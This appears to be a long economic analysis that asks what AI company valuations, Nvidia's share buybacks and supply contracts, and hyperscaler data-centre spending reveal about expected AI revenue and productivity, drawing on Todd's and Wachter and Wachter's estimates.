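Damodaran hasn't shown that AI revenue won't reach the $5 trillion a year that the combined valuations require. Roger Montgomery's *A value investor’s framework for AI* summarises Damodaran's scenarios, which range from under $1 trillion a year, if AI remains a basic productivity tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it broadly replaces workers around the world. AI companies' revenue in August was below $250 billion, so reaching $5 trillion in ten years would take growth of about 35% a year. Omdia's *AI software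 revenue to surpass $200 billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 30% a year from 2025 to 2031, using a narrower definition of AI revenue. At that rate, $250 billion would become about $3.4 trillion in ten years. The combined valuations look too high on that forecast, but the revenue they require is within the range of Damodaran's scenarios.

### From chips to AI software

Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies, which will want to recover what they spend by selling AI services. Benjamin Todd (2024) used this link in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* to infer the expected revenue of the companies that use Nvidia's chips from its share price.

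Todd first estimated how much Nvidia's earnings would have to grow, compared with other companies' earnings, to justify its higher valuation. This comparison roughly cancels out the general discount rate, provided Nvidia is about as risky as the other companies. At Nvidia's margins in May 2024, the price implied that sales of AI chips would rise to over $180 billion a year and then grow at an average rate, reaching about $200 billion by 2027. The remaining steps add the other costs of an AI service.

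| Step | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| AI chips | $200 billion |
| Add 80% for other hardware and electricity | $360 billion |
| Add 40% for the AI companies' labour costs | $504 billion |
| Add normal profits | about $800 billion |

AI software would therefore have to earn about $500 billion a year for these companies to avoid losses, or $800 billion for normal profits. Because AI chips last only a few years, Todd concluded that revenue would have to reach these levels before 2028. Todd also estimated that customers would have to value the services at up to several trillion dollars, assuming AI companies capture about a quarter of the value they create.

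Todd posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers objected to several steps. Wayne Chang argued that the same market value could reflect rapid growth until 2027 or slower growth until 2035, and that a lower discount rate would reduce the revenue required. Chang also found the "trillions" in the title confusing, because economists rarely measure what customers would be willing to pay and nobody has a good intuition for such a figure.

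A commenter called Grayden objected more generally that nobody can derive revenue from a share price. The marginal buyer and seller set the price, and they may not hold the average view. Even an analyst who knows their view has to assume a discount rate, the timing of cash flows, taxes and margins to get to revenue. Grayden did not dispute Todd's numbers, but thought Todd should have called them "consistent with" the share price, a much weaker claim than saying that the price implies them.

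Todd replied that the first estimate concerned only how high Nvidia's profits would eventually have to rise. The dates came from separately assuming that revenue would keep growing at its five-year average of about 35% a year, which roughly matched analysts' forecasts. Todd also argued that Nvidia's margins were already so high that they would probably fall, in which case the chip market would have to be even larger. Todd conceded that the title might need more hedging and agreed that other scenarios could fit the same price.

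Grayden was right about the logic, and Damodaran's figures show how much it matters. Revenue of $483 billion immediately, $678 billion after five years or about $950 billion after ten would each justify a value of $5 trillion. Todd's reply on margins is good, but it makes $180 billion a minimum only if investors require about the usual return and Nvidia keeps its market share. Another commenter doubted that Nvidia would keep its share, since people might run AI on their phones, where Nvidia is weaker.

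### How much AI software earns

Chip sales grew much faster than in Todd's scenario. Nvidia's revenue passed $200 billion in fiscal 2026, at least a year early, and it will probably be more than twice that in fiscal 2027, with over 90% coming from data centres. This growth surprised investors. If they had expected it in January 2024, the shares should have earned roughly the return investors required over the next two years, but the price tripled. Analysts were also surprised. Chang cited a forecast of $138 billion for fiscal 2026, and actual revenue was 56% higher.

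AI software revenue is harder to measure, because published totals count different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found figures for 2025 ranging from $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. The narrowest useful figure for 2026 is the combined revenue of the two leading developers. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Even this sum mixes two accounting methods. You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) explains that when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

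Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that covers the entire AI ecosystem. *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) uses a broad measure, the combined AI-related revenue of 58 listed American companies, including chipmakers. This total can't be used to test Todd's estimate because it counts chip sales as well as revenue from the services that have to pay for the chips.

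| Measure | What it includes | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Third-quarter 2026 revenue, times four | $108 billion |
| Omdia | The AI component of all software sales in 2026 | over $200 billion |
| Understanding AI | The whole AI ecosystem, at October's pace | $345 billion |
| Otto | AI-related revenue in 2026, including hardware | $1,354 billion |

The $345 billion is 4.2 times the figure a year earlier, but it may be too high. In late August, You and Bye cited an Exponential View estimate that put generative AI revenue at close to $200 billion, based on a June figure with double counting removed. OpenAI and Anthropic together added only about $26 billion of yearly revenue between August and October, so the $345 billion probably uses a wider definition.

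The large cloud companies don't report their AI revenue separately. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's cloud business had quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion in mid-2026, up 32% from a year earlier; Amazon's had $42.2 billion, up 37%; and Google's had $24.8 billion, up 82%. If AI caused all of that growth, it added about $32 billion a quarter, or $128 billion a year. Some of this money comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing to serve their own customers, so adding it to those two companies' revenue would count the same dollars twice.

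By any measure that excludes hardware, AI software earns less than the $500 billion Todd's scenario needed, although the deadline is still a year away. The $345 billion would have to grow by 45% to reach $500 billion by the end of 2027, or 2.3-fold to reach $800 billion. Both are slower than last year's pace. However, a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) put OpenAI's stalled revenue nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the fourth quarter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027 and that Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. If both succeed, they will earn about $300 billion between them, and other companies will have to supply the rest.

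Chip purchases are also much larger than the $200 billion Todd assumed, so more software revenue is needed to pay for them. Todd's figures require about $2.50 of software revenue for every dollar spent on chips. According to the economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 while the chip build-out cost about $100 billion, or 30 cents of revenue for every dollar spent on chips.

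This comparison makes the shortfall look worse than it is, because customers use the chips for several years. Suppose chip purchases double every year, from $50 billion to $100 billion, $200 billion and then $400 billion, and each chip lasts four years. If a quarter of each purchase has to be recovered each year, the chip cost in the fourth year is about $188 billion. With Todd's additions for other hardware, electricity and labour, software would have to earn about $470 billion that year to break even. These purchases are close to Nvidia's actual sales, and $345 billion would cover nearly three quarters of that $470 billion. But if purchases then levelled off at $400 billion a year, the required revenue would rise to about $1 trillion within three years. In 2024, Todd thought it made sense for chip spending to run a couple of years ahead of revenue, but said a crash would not be surprising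 if the revenue didn't follow.

### What AI would have to be able to do

AI software revenue could reach $800 billion a year even if models stopped improving. Employers would spend that much if they bought AI tools for 400 million office workers at $2,000 a year each. That is about four times as many people as now pay for ChatGPT, at a higher price than most of them pay, but it would require no new capability.

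AI companies would earn the same $800 billion if their systems could do whole jobs without supervision and they charged $40,000 for each of 20 million workers replaced. If competition then cut the price to $4,000, they would have to replace 200 million workers to earn as much. Replacing that many would transform the world's labour markets, while earning the $800 billion from office software would be an ordinary success. An investor who cared only about revenue would value the two outcomes alike.

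You and Bye similarly distinguish between revenue from progress, meaning better models, and revenue from diffusion, meaning wider adoption of existing models. They estimate that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stops completely, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They note that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but growth that continued for even half that time would be hard to explain by diffusion alone.

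Expected AI revenue, if high enough, is therefore evidence about expected capability. Damodaran starts with the spending that AI could replace. Listed companies worldwide spent about $65 trillion on operating costs in 2025, and American employees earned about $13 trillion. AI revenue of $5 trillion would be about 8% of those operating costs, which is a lot for companies to spend on a tool but quite feasible if AI substitutes for workers. So the combined valuations of AI companies are hard to justify unless AI replaces some labour. But the $500 billion to $800 billion in revenue that Todd derived from Nvidia's price in 2024 is compatible with almost any view of AI's future abilities.

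The figures may not put an upper limit on how much AI progress investors expected. Todd remarked that $800 billion was low for anyone who thought AI could automate a large fraction of jobs before 2030, and inferred that investors did not expect this. But investors may have expected that much automation and also expected other companies to make the profit, or competition to pass most of the benefit on to customers.

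So far, AI revenue has grown without much visible effect on the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI developers already accounted for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output, but that the effects on employment and overall productivity still appeared small. They completed most of their analysis in June.

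## What share buybacks reveal about management's expectations

Analysts who work backwards from a share price have to guess a company's future sales, but Nvidia's directors see customers' orders long before outsiders do. How they use the company's cash could therefore reveal information that the share price doesn't reflect. The board has raised Nvidia's buyback authorisation five times since the AI boom began.

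| Date | Increase | Unspent at the end of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $25 billion | $4.0 billion |
| August 2024 | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| August 2025 | $60 billion | $14.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $80 billion | $38.5 billion |
| September 2026 | $150 billion | $99.0 billion |

The unspent amounts come from OpenCapital's *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit* and, for the last row, from Nvidia (2026). Each August, the board approved more buybacks when the old permission was running low. In September 2026 it approved more only four months after the previous increase, with about $85 billion still unspent, enough for roughly a year at the current pace. The board therefore didn't need to act then, and it may have chosen the timing because the shares had a low multiple or were lagging behind other chipmakers' shares.

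### Permission and spending

In the October quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in buybacks and dividends, and $227.3 billion of its buyback authorisation remained. The change in the unspent amount implies that about $21.7 billion of the $28.1 billion went on buybacks. Since July 2023 Nvidia has spent about $142 billion on its own shares, less than the September increase in the authorisation.

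Companies often buy back fewer shares than they announce. Stephens and Weisbach (1998) followed American buyback programmes from the 1980s and found that companies bought on average 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years. Nvidia has used up its earlier authorisations quickly. It expects to spend all of its current one by the end of fiscal 2028, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia sets biggest-ever buyback plan* (2026), but that would mean spending $227.3 billion in five quarters, or about $45 billion a quarter, twice its recent pace.

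Nvidia has yet to earn most of this money. It had $22.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of July. In the October quarter, it returned 64% of its free cash flow to shareholders. If that percentage holds and dividends stay at about $6 billion a quarter, the plan requires free cash flow of about $80 billion a quarter, nearly twice the October figure. Management must therefore expect chip sales to grow a great deal by January 2028. But it had already told investors this in its August sales forecast, so the authorisation added little to what they knew.

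### The effect on earnings per share

The headline figure of $150 billion looks smaller next to Nvidia's size. It would buy about 2.6% of the company's shares at its early-October market value of $5.8 trillion, and is about 2.3 times Nvidia's $65.3 billion profit in the October quarter.

If a company retires 2.6% of its shares, it divides the same profit among 97.4% as many shares. Earnings per share rise by about 2.7% (1 / 0.974) with no change in the business. This overstates the gain, because the cash would otherwise have earned interest. In government bonds paying 4.7%, $150 billion would earn about $5.9 billion a year after tax, or 2.3% of Nvidia's profit at the October quarter's rate. After subtracting that lost income, earnings per share rise by only about 0.3%.

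The effect of buybacks on earnings per share can add up over many years. Alphabet reduced its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, which raised earnings per share by roughly 2% a year, according to an ING estimate cited in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Nvidia's earnings per share rose by 108% in the year to October, mostly because its net income rose by 105%.

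### Why Nvidia might buy its own shares

*Nvidia's Historic US$150B Share Repurchase Plan* (Liguid, 2026) gives Huang's full statement. He offers two reasons for the buyback: he is confident in the long-term opportunity, and Nvidia generates enough cash to invest in new technology and pay shareholders at the same time. Outsiders have suggested other reasons.

Management may buy back shares because it thinks they are cheap. Hindustan Times suggested that Huang saw a chance to buy before AI development accelerated further. If so, we would expect Nvidia to buy more when its shares are cheaper. Between late October 2025 and late April 2026 it spent just under $12 billion a quarter on buybacks, although the shares were down 11% for the year by 30 March. It then spent about $20 billion and $22 billion in the next two quarters, when the price was higher. This pattern doesn't seem to fit the explanation,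 unless management was judging the shares by their forward multiple, which had fallen.

A simpler explanation is that Nvidia has more cash than good uses for it. Jim Awad, whose firm owns the shares, told NDTV Profit that the company was growing so fast that it had "more money than it knows what to do with". If so, buybacks should rise and fall with cash flow, whatever management thinks of the share price. Nvidia's stated policy works roughly this way. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said in August that the company planned to return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders and had returned 60% so far that year, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

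Excess cash can also be a bad sign. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia just announced a record $60 billion buyback* (2025) warned that companies with huge cash flows and few opportunities for growth can overpay for their own shares. Nvidia's revenue has doubled since then, so its cash came from growth.

The same article mentions that many companies buy shares to make up for new ones they issue to staff. If this were Nvidia's main motive, its share count would stay about level. Over the year to October, Nvidia spent about $65 billion on buybacks, enough for roughly 1.4% of its shares at $190 each. Its earnings per share grew faster than its profit, and the difference implies that the share count fell by 1% to 2%. New shares for staff therefore offset no more than about a third of the buybacks.

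Finally, the board may simply be responding to investors who want payouts. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities wrote that the buyback "is what investors want to see", because Nvidia was sharing its high profit margins with them. Ben Barringer's comparison with Apple also fits this explanation. A board with this motive would announce a large increase when shareholders were restless, but might not spend the money quickly.

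Nvidia's dividend may be a better guide to management's confidence than its buybacks. In May, the company raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, which costs about $24 billion a year (Nvidia, 2026). Investors treat a dividend as a commitment, so cutting it would embarrass management, whereas Nvidia can slow its buybacks without announcing anything. But $24 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's annual profit at the current rate, so management could expect profits to fall by half and still pay the dividend comfortably.

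### What happens after companies announce buybacks

If managers buy back shares when the price is too low, the shares should later do better than those of similar companies. Economists call the difference an *abnormal return*. *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen, 1995) studied buybacks announced between 1980 and 1990 and found an average abnormal return of 12.1% over the following four years. The average was 45.3% for "value" stocks, whose prices are low compared with the book value of the company's assets. Highly priced "glamour" stocks had no positive abnormal return.

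Nvidia is a glamour stock on this measure, despite its low forward multiple, because it earns so much on so few assets that its market value is well over ten times its book value. The study's most favourable result therefore doesn't apply to it.

Newer work has found smaller gains. Lee, Park and Pearson (2019), in *Repurchases after Being Well Known as Good News*, measured abnormal returns over the three years after American announcements:

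| Announcements made in | Average three-year abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | 20.06% |
| 2002–2006 | 2.35% |
| 2007–2014 | 13.88% |

The middle figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then more than half of the companies announcing buybacks were repeat buyers, compared with 5% in 1994, and the repeat buyers did even worse than the rest. Nvidia would count as a repeat buyer, but in the other two periods repeat buyers did better than first-time ones, so being a repeat buyer doesn't predict much by itself. Lee and colleagues also found that executives at the buyback companies received more of their pay in shares and options than executives at similar companies, which gave them a personal reason to support the share price. The researchers argue that a company can hardly be undervalued all the time, so nearly continuous buying needs another explanation.

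Other studies disagree about whether the effect has survived. Fu, Huang and Lin studied 13,992 American buybacks from 1984 to 2008, according to CXO Advisory's *Extinction of the Buyback/Secondary Offering Effect?*. Fu and Huang later reported that the long-run gains had disappeared for recent buybacks. Manconi, Peyer and Vermaelen (2014) looked outside the United States and still found long-run gains in a later version covering 31 countries. Bargeron, Bonaimé and Thomas (2017), in *Timing and Source of Long-Run Returns Following Repurchases*, found that the gains come in sudden steps, when a company announces another buyback or receives a takeover bid, though a bid is unlikely for a company worth more than $3 trillion.

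Company size also matters. *Do Firms Buy Their Stock at Bargain Prices?* (Ben-Rephael, Oded and Wohl, 2011) used disclosures of actual purchases by S&P 500 companies. The smaller companies bought less often and paid less than the average market price, and their shares did unusually well for up to three months afterwards. The large companies showed no such skill. Shares that Nvidia bought on 1 October had lost about 40% of their value by 4 December, but much of that loss resulted from Huang's resignation and the investigation, so it is a poor test of management's judgement about AI.

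Buybacks don't seem to predict better operating performance either. Grullon and Michaely (2004) found no improvement after companies announced buybacks, though the companies did become less risky. They argue that a maturing company runs out of promising projects, returns its spare cash and becomes a safer investment. Applied to Nvidia's buyback, this would mean the company is running out of promising projects, which fits poorly with its sales having just doubled. *An analysis of operating performance* found that, among highly valued companies, only the ratio of market value to book value rose after an announcement.

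Executives give both of the main explanations for buybacks. Brav and co-authors (2005) surveyed 384 financial executives, and about 86% agreed that they buy back shares when the price is good value. The executives also said that buybacks come out of the cash left over after investment. I put more weight on the second explanation because the first makes the executives look good.

The return studies all compare a company's returns with those of similar companies or the market. Even if buybacks were evidence that Nvidia was undervalued, they would be evidence that it was undervalued relative to other shares. An AI boom that raised every chipmaker's share price equally would mostly cancel out in the comparison.

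### Shares or capacity

A board that expected very fast AI progress would try to make more chips before buying back shares. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia turns $10 billion of components and manufacturing into $40 billion of sales, for a gross profit of $30 billion. If it spends the $10 billion on its own shares at 17 times expected earnings, it buys a claim on about $0.6 billion of next year's profit. Any sensible board would therefore choose the extra chips if it could get them.

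Nvidia depends on other companies' factories to make its chips. FactSet reports that in August Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in fiscal 2028, but that supply shortages would limit it to about 70%. Once Nvidia has secured all the supply it can get, spending more cash won't produce many more chips in the short run, so it can buy back shares even if management expects AI to improve extremely quickly.

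A buyback is weak evidence that a board expects fast AI progress. A board that expected progress to stall would also have spare cash, because it would see no point in expanding. Suppose a board has a 60% chance of announcing a buyback like Nvidia's if it expects fast progress and a 50% chance if it expects slow progress. An observer who sees a buyback, and who had thought the two expectations equally likely, should raise the probability that the board expects fast progress from 50% to about 55%. The numbers are guesses, but any similar pair would give a similarly small increase.

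Companies that are optimistic about AI can cut their buybacks, as the hyperscalers did. Alphabet bought back $45 billion of its shares in 2025 and none in 2026, according to *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback* (Hoffman, 2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together cut buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, to $13.6 billion, while doubling their capital spending, according to Murugaboopathy. They raised their dividends slightly. These companies cut buybacks because they wanted to spend more on AI, so an analyst who treats large buybacks as a sign of optimism about AI would mistake them for sceptics.

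Hyperscalers can spend their cash on building their own data centres, and some of them now spend more than their businesses bring in. Much of that money goes to Nvidia, so the same spending boom that keeps hyperscalers' buybacks small is part of the reason Nvidia's are large.

### Supply commitments

Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are a stronger signal of what management expects. These supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July (a figure Manufacturing Dive takes from a securities filing) and $390 billion in October. The $111 billion increase from July to October was about five times what Nvidia spent on buybacks in the same period.

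The supply commitments also cost more to undo. Nvidia can leave a buyback authorisation unspent at no cost, but if demand collapses it may have to pay for components it can't use or compensate its suppliers. This happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when new American export rules stopped sales of a chip designed for China and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase obligations.

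Nvidia is due to take $69 billion of supply by the end of fiscal 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that, according to Tom's Hardware. If revenue reaches about $424 billion this year and then grows by 75%, as Nvidia now forecasts, it will be about $742 billion in fiscal 2028. At the expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, the direct cost of those sales would be about $204 billion, almost exactly the $203 billion of supply due that year. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia buys components some months before it sells the finished systems. But it suggests that management has contracted for nearly all the supply it needs to meet its forecast.

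For fiscal 2029, the contracts would support sales of only about $335 billion at the same margin. Nvidia has plenty of time to order more, so the lower figure isn't a forecast of a slump. Management has so far made a firm bet on demand through January 2028 and a much smaller one on the following year.

Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Nvidia attributes the latest rise mainly to multiyear contracts for memory, and Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* partly attributes the surge in Nvidia's spending commitments to the growing cost of memory chips. If the price of memory doubles, a contract for the same amount doubles in value. A company that expects a shortage also has good reason to sign early, to secure supply and keep it from competitors, even if its view of final demand hasn't changed.

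Nvidia also helps create the demand it is preparing for. Kress expected about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI developers that Nvidia supports through investments or credit guarantees. In November Kress promised to examine new investments, commitments and guarantees rigorously, according to *Nvidia Aktie*, a German account of the earnings call. If Nvidia reduces this support, some customers may order fewer chips, regardless of how good AI becomes.

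Nvidia's investments in AI developers are a more direct bet on capability than the buybacks or the supply contracts. By August, it had put nearly $50 billion into leading developers, and Huang's only regret was not investing more and sooner. The value of these investments depends heavily on how good the developers' models become, but Nvidia gains even if the models disappoint, because the developers spend much of their money on its chips.

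## What data-centre spending reveals, and how investment cycles distort it

Nvidia's customers are risking far more money on AI than Nvidia is. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, most of it for data centres. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Companies would be unlikely to spend this much unless they expected to sell or use the computing, so economists have tried to infer managers' beliefs from the spending.

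*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to infer expectations about AI from investment. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the hedge fund Point72. They added up the capital spending of five companies and forecast it to 2027. The table compares their June figures with the companies' October guidance, in billions of dollars.

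| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, June study | 2026, October guidance | 2027, June study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | about 795 | 1,090 |

(The October total keeps the study's $65 billion for Oracle.)

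The five companies are therefore on course to spend about 5% more in 2026 than the study forecast, and roughly twice as much as in 2025. The doubling is slightly exaggerated because Microsoft's and Oracle's 2025 figures are for fiscal years that ended in the middle of that year, while their 2026 figures cover roughly the calendar year. The study leaves out these two companies' spending in the second half of 2025, which was about $70 billion.

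No company has published a figure for 2027, but Amazon has told investors to expect meaningfully higher spending than in 2026, and Alphabet has told them to expect a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter based their estimates on signed leases, customer contracts and supply agreements. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Wachter and Wachter had expected xAI to spend $60 billion.

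Companies' data-centre spending can change even when their expectations about AI don't. Meta raised its spending guidance by $10 billion in April, partly because components had become more expensive. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

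### From spending to expected productivity

Each extra dollar a company spends on machines earns less than the one before, so to maximize profit it should keep spending until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. If something makes all the machines more productive, the last dollar earns more than that, and the company should expand until it earns 40 cents again.

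In the study's notation, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity z and its stock of capital K:

Output = z^(1 − α) × K^α

The exponent α, which the study sets at one third, measures how strongly output responds to capital. One more dollar of capital adds α × (z / K)^(1 − α) to output, and companies expand until this equals the 40 cents. If the 40 cents stays the same, so must z / K, the ratio of productivity to capital. A company whose productivity rises 2.7-fold will therefore want 2.7 times as much capital, and an economist who observes the increase in capital can infer the increase in productivity.

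Wachter and Wachter start from 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. They assume that this spending only replaced worn-out equipment. If 25% of the capital stock wears out each year, the stock was then $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion.

Now let M be the factor by which productivity rose. The study treats the whole expansion as if it happened in 2024. In that year, the companies replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it from $620 billion to $620 billion × M. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending over the four years, in billions, is

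620 × (0.25 + M − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × M) = 620 × (1.75M − 0.75)

Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 is 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090, or $2,452 billion. Solving for M gives

M = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

If managers are investing sensibly, those who spend this much must believe that AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive. In their slides for the study, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the sector's capital would have to earn about $680 billion a year, up from $240 billion before the boom. The extra $440 billion is what would have to be left after staff and other running costs, and it exceeds the AI ecosystem's entire revenue, which the broad estimate puts at $345 billion a year at October's pace.

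The 2.7 is sensitive to several assumptions, and the table shows how it changes when one of them does. The values for slower wear and late expansion come from Wachter and Wachter, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the calculation | M |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Add the October guidance and the missing half-year | 2.8 |
| Also add SpaceX's spending plans | 3.1 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 |
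| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 |
| Most of the expansion comes late in the period | 3.4–5.0 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since spending rose every year instead of peaking in 2024. If companies expand late, they spend less on replacing the new machines before the end of 2027, so more of the $2,452 billion must be expansion. But companies may be building partly for advances they expect later, which would make the jump that has already happened smaller. A range of roughly 2 to 5 seems fair.

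### Productivity, capability and dates

Like AI revenue, productivity in this calculation can rise even if models don't improve. The formula does not include how much additional computing improves AI.

Executives also justify the spending mainly by pointing to demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on Amazon's or Alphabet's earnings calls.

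Meta's plans show how much growth in use a company may be counting on. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain comes from using less computing, use of Muse will have to grow about tenfold just to keep its present machines busy, and Meta is buying more. Some of the new machines will train new models or serve Meta's other products, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

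Capital spending is better evidence than a share price of when profits are expected, because much of the equipment has a short life. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. A server installed in 2026 has to pay for itself by about 2032, or by 2030 if Wachter and Wachter's four-year life is right. Profits in 2040 can support Alphabet's share price, but they would come too late to recover the cost of that server. The rest of the spending went on data centres, parts of which last up to 40 years.

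### Scenarios for growth by 2030

Wachter and Wachter then ask how much the whole economy would grow. They assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Growth in GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
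| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

(The study's introduction gives about 40% for the highest scenario, but its abstract, results table and conclusion all give 58%.)

The growth figures follow almost entirely from the size of the sector. Before the boom, it produced 3.1% of the economy's output. If that grows 2.7-fold, total output rises by 1.7 × 3.1%, or about 5%. Three such jumps multiply the sector's output by about 19.5, which adds some 57% to total output. These gains would come on top of the economy's usual growth, and they exclude any benefit to other industries. Even 5% is far more than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 from the tasks AI could perform.

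Wachter and Wachter assumed the probabilities rather than deriving them from the spending data. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and the years around 2029 because many forecasts of advanced AI point to them. They cite, among others, the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2028. Using the scenarios as market evidence for a 2028 timeline would therefore count the forecasters' opinion twice.

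For the years after 2030, the study assumes a 4% yearly chance of another jump, derived from the stock market. The S&P 500 has a dividend yield of 1.06%. If investors require a real return of 8%, dividends must grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives roughly that growth on average. This derivation is weak because it applies the growth expected of 500 companies to the AI sector alone and ignores buybacks. If buybacks added 1.5 percentage points to the yield, the implied chance would be about 3%.

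### Mistakes and races

The calculation reveals companies' beliefs only if they are trying to make money and know how to. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that this was an assumption but defended it, saying that the largest American companies have allocated capital well for some 20 years. The interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that they had grown mostly by buying competitors, and that almost everything Meta had tried on its own had failed.

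Whether managers are right matters a great deal to a forecaster who treats their expectations as evidence about AI, but not to one who only wants to know what they expect. Very few people make these spending decisions. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting rights, so the company's spending of about $140 billion this year depends largely on his view.

Shareholders in some of these companies seemed less convinced. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% and Amazon's about 7% after their October results, although both companies' cloud businesses were growing fast. The spending wasn't the only reason, since both companies missed analysts' forecasts and Alphabet's search business had slowed.

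A race between the companies could also inflate spending. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that companies competing for a prize that only one can win may spend more than is worthwhile for the group. Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion to the winner, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With two companies, each does best to spend $250 billion, for a total of $500 billion. With five, each spends $160 billion, so the total is 60% higher, at $800 billion, even though expectations about AI are the same.

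Even in this race, the companies spend less in total than the prize is worth. A forecaster can therefore still infer from their spending that they expect a very large prize, but not that each extra data centre will be productive.

Wachter and Wachter respond to the race objection by applying their formula to each company separately, as if that company expected to be the only survivor.

| Company | Spending in 2022 | Spending, 2024–2027 | M |
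|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

They conclude that the expected jump is large for each company. But a company's figure can include customers it hopes to take from the other four, and the five can't all succeed, so the response is only partly convincing.

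The differences between companies are also a poor guide to which is most optimistic. Oracle's figure is high mainly because it had little cloud capacity in 2022. Amazon's 2022 spending included warehouses and delivery equipment. If half of that spending had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, excluding it would raise Amazon's M from 2.0 to 3.0.

### When building too little costs more

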